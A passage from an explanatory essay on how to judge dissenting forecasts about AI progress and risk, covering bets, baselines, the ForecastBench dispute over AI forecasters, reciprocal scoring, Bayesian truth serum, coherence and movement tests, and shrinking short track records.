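| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
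| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, as good as admired examples | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

This format largely cancels out the effect of the pace of progress on the forecaster's score. In a year of fast progress, AI completes more of both kinds of task, which improves the score on the 80% tasks and worsens it on the 20% tasks. The score therefore mainly reflects whether the forecaster can tell easier tasks from harder ones. The blogger's own conclusion, that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than expected, isn't protected in this way, because one fast year affects all ten results.

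Five pairs of forecasts, each with one task rated 80% likely and one rated 20%, are far too few to judge anyone. If a 20% task counts as a correct call when AI doesn't manage it, a well-calibrated forecaster will average eight correct calls out of ten. A forecaster who exaggerates, so that their 80% tasks happen 65% of the time and their 20% tasks 35%, will still make at least eight correct calls about a quarter of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the exaggeration, a scorer needs about 30 pairs, which would take six years at five pairs a year, though shorter deadlines would help.

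Showing that the forecaster knows more than other people takes longer and requires their forecasts on the same tasks. If the consensus is 50% on every task and the forecaster is right to say 80% or 20%, this takes the about 90 questions calculated earlier, or 45 pairs. If the forecaster differs from the consensus by only ten points, it takes nearly 400 pairs. In January, people whose views the blogger respected had called the forecasts somewhat too bullish, so the forecasts may have been mildly contrarian, but we can't tell who did better without those people's numbers.

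Pairs also need wording that an outsider can apply. The two AI models disagreed about whether the birthday party had probably happened without anyone documenting it. AI had proved new theorems by August, but some people doubted it could write them up well enough for a journal. The blogger, who had mainly been thinking of the mathematics, called the task beaten "in spirit". A stricter grader would need to know in January whether the writing counted.

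### What a bet reveals

When two people give an event different probabilities, they can bet on it at any odds in between. If a concerned person puts the chance at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, they might agree that the concerned person risks $10 to win $90. The bet shows only that one puts the chance above 10% and the other below it, not how far above or below. In general, someone who risks x to win y should believe that the chance of winning is above x/(x + y).

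The size of the stake makes a bet harder to interpret. A commentator may treat a likely loss on a small stake as the price of publicity, while people who can't afford to lose a large one will refuse even a bet they consider favourable. A dissenter who seeks out an opponent with extreme views can get generous odds and win without forecasting better than the consensus, so a scorer should compare the dissenter's forecast with the consensus forecast on the day of the bet. Some bettors also win by exploiting a bet's wording. Astral Codex Ten warns that traders on prediction markets do this when the rules differ from what the market was plainly meant to predict.

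Bets on extinction have a further problem, because someone who correctly predicts it can't collect. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got round this by having Caplan, the sceptic, pay first, so that Yudkowsky could spend the money before the predicted extinction. Caplan gave him $100, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

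Paying in advance turns the bet into a loan. Doubling the money in thirteen years equals an interest rate of 5.5% a year above inflation, so whether Yudkowsky should accept depends on what else he could do with $100.

| Yudkowsky's alternative return, above inflation | Chance of doom by 2030 at which he breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% a year | 50% |
| 2% a year | 35% |
| 5% a year | 6% |

Someone willing to borrow at 5.5% should take the money even if they see no danger. We can therefore infer little about Yudkowsky's probability from the bet unless we know his finances. Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay.

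Marcus and Brundage's bet on ten tasks is easier to interpret, because both men will be around to settle it. It runs until the end of 2027, and Marcus's September count of the tasks achieved is out of date. A bet pays out only once, however many tasks it covers. If both men published a probability for each task, a scorer could compare ten forecasts from each.

### Three baselines

A scorer still has to compare a winning bet or a good record with what an ordinary forecaster would have said. The simplest baseline is to extend the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10–15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. So far, Cowen's forecast looks clearly better than Silver's but hardly better than the trend. The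 Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended a line through past scores and projected that AI would match the best human forecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

The second baseline is the consensus on the day of the forecast, because a consensus even ten days older can be easier to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared two prices for each of 3,175 resolved prediction-market questions, one from the day forecasts were due and one from ten days before. The later prices had a Brier score of 0.077 and the earlier ones 0.084. Someone who copied the later price would therefore beat the earlier one by an average of 0.007 per question, which a scorer could mistake for a small amount of skill.

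AI forecasts can serve as a third baseline for questions that no market or panel has answered. In an Astral Codex Ten test, FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. At that price, anyone can record an AI forecast on the same day as a dissenter's and later use it as evidence of what was foreseeable. The AI forecast has to be made that day because a newer model's training data may include the outcome.

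Such a baseline is weakest on questions about AI, since AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress. The same two systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, with checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, didn't accept those figures because he thought an event this unusual was probably outside what the systems were good at. He may be right, but he admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasts the first time they conflicted with his views.

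### The dispute over ForecastBench

How much to trust this third baseline depends partly on a dispute about ForecastBench. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. A test of whether it and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so either could still be modestly more accurate.

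Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores were two years old. The superforecasters had forecast once, in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to revise, though they normally work in teams and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute has acknowledged the same weakness. Good Judgment also pointed to Metaculus, which tests professionals and bots on the same new questions and had reported large leads for the professionals. In Metaculus' summer 2026 contest, whose results came out in December, the professionals' lead was too small to distinguish from luck. A commenter on an earlier institute report made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single AI model with a crowd's median is unfair to the AI.

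Good Judgment's other main objection was that AI systems could be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows many of them the current price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus then calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price unchanged. The table uses ForecastBench's index, on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 50.

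| Forecaster, on market questions | Score in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price they were shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, from 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest, and each looks better than the price when tested alone (p = 0.017 and 0.004). Dominus thinks testing each alone is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some cited them in their reasoning, so the objection about copying applies to both sides of the comparison.

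An AI forecaster that stays close to the market provides an easy record of the consensus, and a dissenter who beats it over many questions has beaten a meaningful baseline. But the forecaster can't show whether the consensus was mistaken, and many of the best questions about AI danger have no active market for it to copy. Without market prices, ForecastBench's own models did barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, so a scorer should check how an AI system performs without them before using it as a baseline for those questions.

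## Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Researchers have looked for ways to judge forecasts on questions that won't resolve for decades, either by comparing them with other people's forecasts or by checking whether one person's probabilities are consistent with each other.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for questions that nobody can resolve. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Both teams answer the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The organiser then pays each forecaster more the closer their answer is to the other team's median.

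Forecasters who expect the other team to be skilled and careful will expect its median to be near the truth, so their best guess at that median is their own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls accuracy the stable "Schelling point", an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other can settle on a Schelling point other than the accurate answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same forecast of pandemic deaths. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if Anna always does the work, Bob and Charlie know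 that someone will, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same answer.

Contrarians don't meet the last of these conditions. In the researchers' formal model, a forecaster gives weight α to being right and weight π to winning the prize. The best forecast to submit is

f = (α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

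Under the model's assumption that everyone's information is unbiased, the two quantities in the numerator are equal and forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. But suppose a dissenter believes the chance of some event is 50% and expects the others to say 10%. A dissenter who cares equally about being right and winning the prize will submit 30%. One who cares only about the prize will submit 10%, and nobody will learn about the disagreement.

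### What the experiments tested

In June 2021 the researchers asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and Covid-19 vaccinations. They told one group that accuracy would be judged by the outcomes and another that it would be judged by closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The five best forecasters in each group would win $100. They told a third group that its prizes would be drawn at random.

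The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the unscored group's average. More negative figures are better.

| Group | People | Error of best guesses | Error of whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

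The two scored groups' best guesses were almost equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both groups beat the unscored group. When the researchers also counted the ranges people gave, scoring against outcomes worked slightly better (p = 0.03). Reciprocal scoring could still be noticeably worse for best guesses, because the difference between the two scored groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.14 either way, which is most of the 0.19 gained by scoring against outcomes.

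Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this experiment had ordinary people predict superforecasters' answers, instead of having two similar groups predict each other's. Ordinary people could reasonably assume that superforecasters knew more than they did, and anyone who assumes this has good reason to look for the truth. Contrarians believe they know more than the superforecasters, at least on the disputed question, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

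The second experiment did use two teams, each with about a dozen forecasters who had excellent records. In August 2020 they forecast US deaths from Covid-19, with and without policies such as a mask mandate or school closures. The teams ranked the policies by lives saved in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020).

However, the forecasts of total deaths were too low. The median across both teams was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A pessimist who had said 350,000 for 2020 would have been much closer to the official count than the median was, but would have earned less than someone who said 280,000. The forecasters did give about a one-in-four chance that the toll would reach the higher figure.

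In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, but estimated the average difference at only 15%.

### The penalty for a correct dissenter

The main objection to rewarding agreement is that it encourages people to keep special knowledge to themselves. Lehmann explains this with a game in which two players see the same picture and win if they give it the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

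Karger and colleagues reply that teams should be large and share information freely. Suppose a forecaster has read a revealing article in an obscure language, and each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster should assume the other team knows about it.

But the median will hardly move unless the person who finds the article also persuades much of the team. The reply works best for a plain fact that everyone will accept once they see it. Dissenters on AI mostly disagree about how to interpret evidence that everyone has read, and months of argument in the 2022 tournament did little to change people's minds about that.

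The researchers also say that forecasters won't expect bias from people with strong records. But they might expect it on AI, because superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded a dissenter who noticed this for repeating the underestimate.

Friends on opposite teams could also cheat by agreeing on an answer, so Karger and colleagues recommend keeping members anonymous and using more than two teams. Lehmann describes an experiment with a related method in which players quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and were less truthful than people who received a fixed fee. However, the game was unusually easy to cheat, and it required no difficult research that people on a fixed fee might have skipped.

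*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters in the best fifth at predicting other people's forecasts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for those in the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This is some evidence that people with low estimates understood their opponents' arguments better.

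People often assume that others think as they do, which could also explain why some forecasters predict a group's views well. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 1%, so someone who also said 1% could predict that group well without understanding anyone's argument, while someone who said 32% and made the same assumption would be far off. Dissenters who predict the consensus correctly show that they know what they are rejecting, but they may still be wrong to reject it.

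### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed a way to remove the bias towards the consensus. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer scores highly if it is more common than people collectively predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

In a standard form, the score of someone who chose answer k is

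ln(actual share of k / predicted share of k) + Σ actual share × ln(own predicted share / actual share)

The predicted share in the first term is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The second term sums over all possible answers. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, so it rewards people for accurately predicting others' answers.

In an invented example, 30% of a large panel say that an AI system is dangerous. These dissenters predict that 25% of the panel will say so, and the majority predict 10%. The geometric means of the predictions are 13.2% for "dangerous" and 85.2% for "safe".

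| Answer | Actual share | Score for the answer | Score for predicting others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 30% | ln(0.30/0.132) = 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| Safe | 70% | ln(0.70/0.852) = −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.35 |

The minority wins because its view was more than twice as common as the panel expected. This rule rewards honest answers because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who thinks the system is dangerous will expect that view to be more common than someone who thinks it is safe would, and will therefore expect the panel as a whole to underestimate how common it is.

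The rule can also favour an informed minority on a question that misleads most people. Suppose 85% of a panel would accept a claim if it were true, but 60% would accept it even if it were false, because a superficially good argument supports it. Panellists who know this, but not whether the claim is true, will predict that between 60% and 85% will accept it. If the claim is false, only 60% accept it, fewer than predicted. "False" is then surprisingly common, so the correct 40% score better.

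Nobody knows how opinion on AI catastrophe would divide if the danger were real or if it weren't, so panellists can't make this kind of prediction. If 30% of the panel in the first example had believed a baseless rumour instead of having good evidence, the table would look the same. The rule can also penalise a lone dissenter whom everyone knows about. If one panellist in 300 gives an answer that the others predicted 1% would give, the answer scores ln(0.0033/0.01), or −1.1.

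Answering honestly is the best strategy only if people start with the same prior beliefs, draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, and expect others to be honest. The original version of the method also needs a large group and a choice between fixed answers, so it can't directly score a stated probability. Lehmann notes that in published data people often start from very different beliefs, and that no study using the method has reported checking for this.

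Most experiments haven't tested the formula itself either. The researchers only told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining how. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it often works. In one experiment, people giving away real money donated 44% of their earnings, while people asked a hypothetical question said they would give 77%. The hypothetical figure fell to 47% when participants were told that honesty would earn the most. That claim might have had the same effect without a formula behind it.

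One experiment left out the claim and showed people only their running scores, and they gradually stopped saying that they recognised invented names. Lehmann considers the overall evidence too weak to recommend any of these methods for policy or business yet.

### When a predicted vote is not a probability

The first survey of LEAP, an expert panel, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked experts to predict what percentage of panellists would say at that date that each scenario was the best match, which turns a vague question into one that can be scored. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid" and 28% "slow".

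The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, first reported these figures as probabilities, saying that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. In November 2025 critics objected that the question had asked for a share of votes. The two differ, just as forecasting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote differs from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning. The table shows three sets of beliefs that all lead to a forecast of about 23%.

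| What an expert might believe | Chance that most panellists choose "rapid" |
|---|---|
| Progress will certainly be middling, and 23% of the panel will call it rapid | 0% |
| There is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and otherwise nobody will | 23% |
| There is a 38% chance of progress that 60% of the panel will call rapid, and otherwise nobody will | 38% |

An institute staff member at first defended the original reading, arguing that methods such as reciprocal scoring also rely on a group's judgment. By early December the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would choose "rapid". It also agreed to make clear that panellists were choosing the best match, because critics had complained that even the "slow" scenario involved a lot of progress and that there was no option with less.

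The correction matters when looking for contrarians in the data, because a panellist who is certain that progress will be rapid, but thinks colleagues will refuse to admit it, has to give a low number. Also asking for each panellist's own probability would reveal the disagreement.

### Probabilities that don't fit together

Coherence checks need only one person's forecasts, and test whether they obey the rules of probability. An event can't be less likely by a later deadline than by an earlier one, and the chances that something will and won't happen must add up to 100%. A forecast must also equal the average of its conditional versions, weighted by how likely each condition is.

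This invented forecaster breaks all three rules:

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2028 | 45% |
| AGI by the end of 2030 | 40% |
| No AGI by the end of 2030 | 65% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2030 | 30% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, if it doesn't | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 8% |

The forecast probability of AGI by 2030 is lower than that of AGI by 2028, and the probabilities of AGI and no AGI by 2030 add up to 105%. If the chance of AGI by 2030 is 40%, the conditional forecasts of catastrophe (30% with AGI by 2030 and 5% without it) imply an overall chance of 15% (0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05), not the stated 8%.

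A forecaster who gives a 45% chance of AGI by 2028 but a 40% chance by 2030 has made an error, and a scorer can show this without waiting for 2030. Replacing both numbers with 42.5% would improve the two forecasts' combined Brier score whether AGI arrives by 2028, between 2028 and 2030, or later. Karger and colleagues used a similar check in their first experiment, excluding 72 of 1,479 people for giving impossible ranges on at least two questions, such as a 25th percentile below the 5th.

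But coherence is easy to achieve. A forecaster can be coherent while giving AI catastrophe a 99% chance or a zero chance, and can remove contradictions without learning anything about AI. The check is more useful for finding out what a dissent depends on. If the forecaster in the table decides to keep the 8%, a listener can ask which of the other numbers was wrong.

### Whether someone changes their mind too much

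Forecasts can also be inconsistent over time. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test for this in 2021. It follows from the rule that a rational person's current forecast p equals the average of the later forecasts p′ that the person might hold, which gives

E[(p′ − p)²] = p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)]

where E means the expected value. The left side is movement, the squared change in the forecast. The right side is the expected fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. With several revisions, the scorer adds up the squared changes and compares the total with the fall in uncertainty from the first forecast to the last. A forecaster whose movement is greater on average is overreacting to news, and one whose movement is smaller is reacting too little.

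Take someone whose forecasts for one event are 0.30, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.60.

| Revision | Movement | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 to 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Whole series | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The forecaster ended 0.03 more uncertain than at the start, although 0.17 of movement should on average come with a 0.17 fall in uncertainty. This suggests overreaction but doesn't prove it, because the rule holds only on average and news sometimes does reverse. A rational forecaster who starts at 0.30 can have up to a 60% chance of reaching 0.50, then a 71% chance of falling back to 0.30, then a 50% chance of reaching 0.60. These multiply to 21%, so even a perfectly rational person could swing this much about one time in five. A scorer needs many such series, preferably on unrelated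 questions, before blaming the forecaster.

One of the forecasters behind "AI 2027", a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, explained the same idea informally when a reader asked whether uncertainty about the date of automated coding would fall over the next year. The forecaster answered that it should fall "in expectation" but could easily rise. For instance, if progress disappointed, the forecast might spread over many more years.

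The test can't detect ignorance. Someone who says 99% every year passes until the question resolves, because their forecast doesn't move and its uncertainty doesn't fall. Someone who always repeats a sensible base rate passes for the same reason.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published enough revisions to show how such a test would work on a real contrarian's forecasts, and what it would need. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Since January 2026 the group has also published median dates for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

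| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

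In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. Lifland attributes his 2025 changes mainly to corrections and improvements to the group's model. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said that coding agents had improved faster than expected. The two had shortened their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

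In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they felt somewhat more confident because three methods of estimating the date had given similar answers. The methods used time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. But each forecaster had chosen the inputs for all three, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it would have been if the estimates were independent.

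Less than three months later they made their largest change of the year. METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). All of them now expected that during 2027 a company would probably have AI researchers good enough to replace its human ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

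The medians alone don't show that this history is erratic. Some movement towards later dates is automatic when an event hasn't happened. Someone who always sees a 10% chance per year has a median 6.6 years away, and next year it will still be 6.6 years away, so the median date will be a year later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 during 2025. That is too much to explain this way, so he had changed his mind, though not necessarily by too much.

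To answer it with the movement test, a scorer would need his probability at every revision for one fixed event, such as the arrival of an automated coder by November 2027. That probability was 50% in August 2026, because November 2027 was then his median. It was lower in January and April, but the medians don't show how much lower. It could have gone from 10% to 30% to 50%, or from 35% to 40% to 50%. The first path has more than six times as much movement as the second.

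Medians also hide how far apart two people are. These are the August forecasts for an automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates are about two years apart. Their 10% dates are only five months apart, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. Someone planning for the earliest plausible date would get nearly the same date from either forecast.

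Newspapers made another mistake in early 2026 when they reported that the authors had delayed their forecast. Several compared the new medians with 2027, which had been the scenario's most likely single year. This overstated the change, because in April 2025 Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

The clearest evidence of an error is a forecast from August, when even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the group's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. If METR's estimate is right, that is a bad miss, with a log score of at least 3.2, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the outcome is uncertain. The miss suggests that the model was overconfident, but the error was toward too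 little speedup, so it gives no reason to think these forecasters expect too much from AI.

### What could identify a good contrarian

Three hypothetical forecasters illustrate the limits of these tests. The first has said for ten years, without good reason, that AI has a 99% chance of destroying humanity. The second copies the expert median. The third disagrees with the experts for good reasons and turns out to be right.

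| Forecaster | Coherent? | Reasonable movement? | Can predict the consensus? | Reciprocal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 99% | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Poor, if honest |
| Copies the median | Yes | If the experts' is | Yes | Good |
| Informed dissenter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Poor, if honest |

Checks on coherence and movement can identify forecasters who contradict themselves or whose forecasts swing with the news, but a stubborn crank can pass both. Reciprocal scoring gives the crank and the informed dissenter the same bad result. Prelec's rule could favour the dissenter if enough others shared the view, but it would also favour a shared mistake.

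A dissenter has a better chance of standing out if a scorer compares the forecast with a *later* consensus. Lehmann describes proxy scoring rules, a family of methods that use a group's combined estimate in place of the unknown outcome. A scorer can apply this idea to a contrarian by taking the formula for the gain over the consensus, (c − q)(c + q − 2o), and replacing the outcome o with the consensus forecast from a year or two later. The formula contains o but not its square, so the expected gain stays the same as long as the later consensus is right on average.

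Suppose experts put an event at 20% and a dissenter says 50%. A year later, both forecasts are scored by their squared distance from the experts' new forecast. If the experts have moved to 40%, the dissenter beats their original forecast by 0.03. If they are still at 20%, the dissenter loses by 0.09. A single result could be luck, but these results can be collected over many questions, including ones that won't resolve for decades. Metaculus' central date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had moved several years closer before anyone announced one, so people who expected an early proof were already gaining.

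This test depends on the experts changing their views because of evidence. They may instead be following a fashion, or the dissenter may have persuaded them by skilled argument, in which case a persuasive crank would score well. Scorers can reduce the second problem by using a panel that doesn't know which forecasts it is judging and by asking its members what changed their minds.

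## How much weight to give a dissenting forecast

Few dissenters on AI have a record long enough to prove skill, but listeners still have to decide how much weight to give their forecasts. The right weight depends partly on how reliable the consensus is, because someone who disagrees with a reliable consensus is probably wrong.

### How reliable the consensus is

A team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University published the largest check so far in the journal PNAS in 2026. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the team examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve subjects over ten years. The forecasts were well calibrated overall but systematically biased in some of the most consequential subjects. The forecast probabilities were too high for events involving military conflict,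 international relations and technology, and too low for events involving elections.

*The knowability of the future*, a preprint of the study, says that calibration is already visible a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when information is scarce. Forecasts then become more accurate mainly because people get better at telling which events will happen.

Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, wrote of the overall result, "Can't beat that." Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objected that a sports market could give every team a 50% chance and be perfectly calibrated without providing any information. The objection matters for dissenters. If the consensus gives each of 100 events a 20% chance and 20 happen, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish those 20 events from the other 80.

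| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 20% every time | 0.16 |
| Dissenter who always goes higher | 40% every time | 0.20 |
| Dissenter who picks out events | 60% for 20 events, of which 12 happen; 10% for the other 80, of which 8 happen | 0.12 |

A well-calibrated consensus is strong evidence against a dissenter who always leans the same way, but very little against one who can say which forecasts are wrong. Real markets do contain information, however. When Decker compared them with several other kinds of forecast, only sports bookmakers' odds did about as well.

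Prices also mean different things on different subjects. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to fit the equation

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). If a is close to zero, a value of b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. Political prices had this fault at almost every distance from the outcome. A political contract priced at 70% a week before it resolved really had about an 83% chance. Across all subjects, b averaged 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead. With b at 1.32 and no other bias, a price of 10% would mean about 5%.

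Le's results imply that markets tend to overrate unlikely events when the outcome is far off, which counts slightly against alarmed dissenters. But Le excluded prices below 5% and had no separate category for technology, so the results don't show whether a 2% forecast of AI catastrophe is too high.

The bias on technology in Gilead's study is the opposite of what has happened with AI, where forecasters have repeatedly expected too little progress. Technology is a much broader category than AI and could easily include many questions about whether a company will launch a product on time. The record of forecasts on AI benchmarks is a better guide to a question about those benchmarks than an average over all technology, though the broader result may be more useful when the question is whether a company will keep its own deadline.

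### Shrinking a short record

A dissenter who has beaten the consensus so far will probably beat it by less in future, because part of the lead was luck. Statisticians allow for this by shrinking the lead towards the average for similar people. The fraction to keep is called the reliability of the record:

reliability = variance of true skill / (variance of true skill + variance of luck)

Suppose forecasters' true average gains over the consensus have a standard deviation of 0.01, and luck over 25 questions has a standard deviation of 0.02. The reliability is then 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.0004), or 0.2. If the average forecaster ties with the consensus, we should expect someone who has led it by 0.04 to lead by 0.008 in future. The same lead over 100 questions would have a reliability of 0.5 and an expected future lead of 0.02.

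The average to shrink towards matters as much as the reliability. If dissenters of this kind usually do worse than the consensus by 0.02, the expected future result is

−0.02 + 0.2 × (0.04 + 0.02) = −0.008

Dissenters who became known for one startling hit may well be people who have done well so far but will probably do badly in future, since Denrell and Fang found that economists with more correct extreme forecasts had worse records overall.

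The more room there is to improve on the consensus, the more forecasters' skill can vary. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* makes a rough guess for geopolitical questions. If a market gives 50% to an event that is going to happen, the best possible AI forecaster would on average say between 54% and 62%. For a calibrated forecaster, that corresponds to a Brier score between 0.02 and 0.06 better than the market's. A human commentator who beat the market by 0.04 on such questions would be in the range of the best possible forecaster, so most of that lead is probably luck.

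The essay's guess comes from loose comparisons with chess, sports and past improvements in forecasting. Its author also thinks AI might be different, because someone who understood both AI and economics well enough might be able to say almost for certain whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. If so, skill could vary more on AI than on elections, and a dissenter's record would need less shrinking. Nobody has yet measured how much skill varies on AI questions.

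In the November 2026 Senate elections, for example, superforecasters had a small lead over the prediction market Polymarket. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score over 16 races of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market. These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, but a Republican win would have widened the gap.

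In the four races for which Good Judgment detailed both final forecasts, the superforecasters and the market typically differed by about 0.085. If the other races were similar, superforecasters with exactly correct probabilities could have expected to lead the market by 0.085², or about 0.007. Their actual lead was 0.015, so at least half of it was luck. The superforecasters also gave the Democrat a better chance than the market did in all four races, and all four Democrats won. One correct belief about the national mood could explain most of this, so the 16 races may be equivalent to only a few independent questions.

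### What a person adds to the crowd

In 2015, the psychologists David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed judging forecasters by what they add to a group. Their method calculates the group's score with and without each member, drops members who make it worse, and weights the others by how much they improve it. It did better than both a simple average and weighting people by their own accuracy when tested on forecasts of current events by more than a thousand people.

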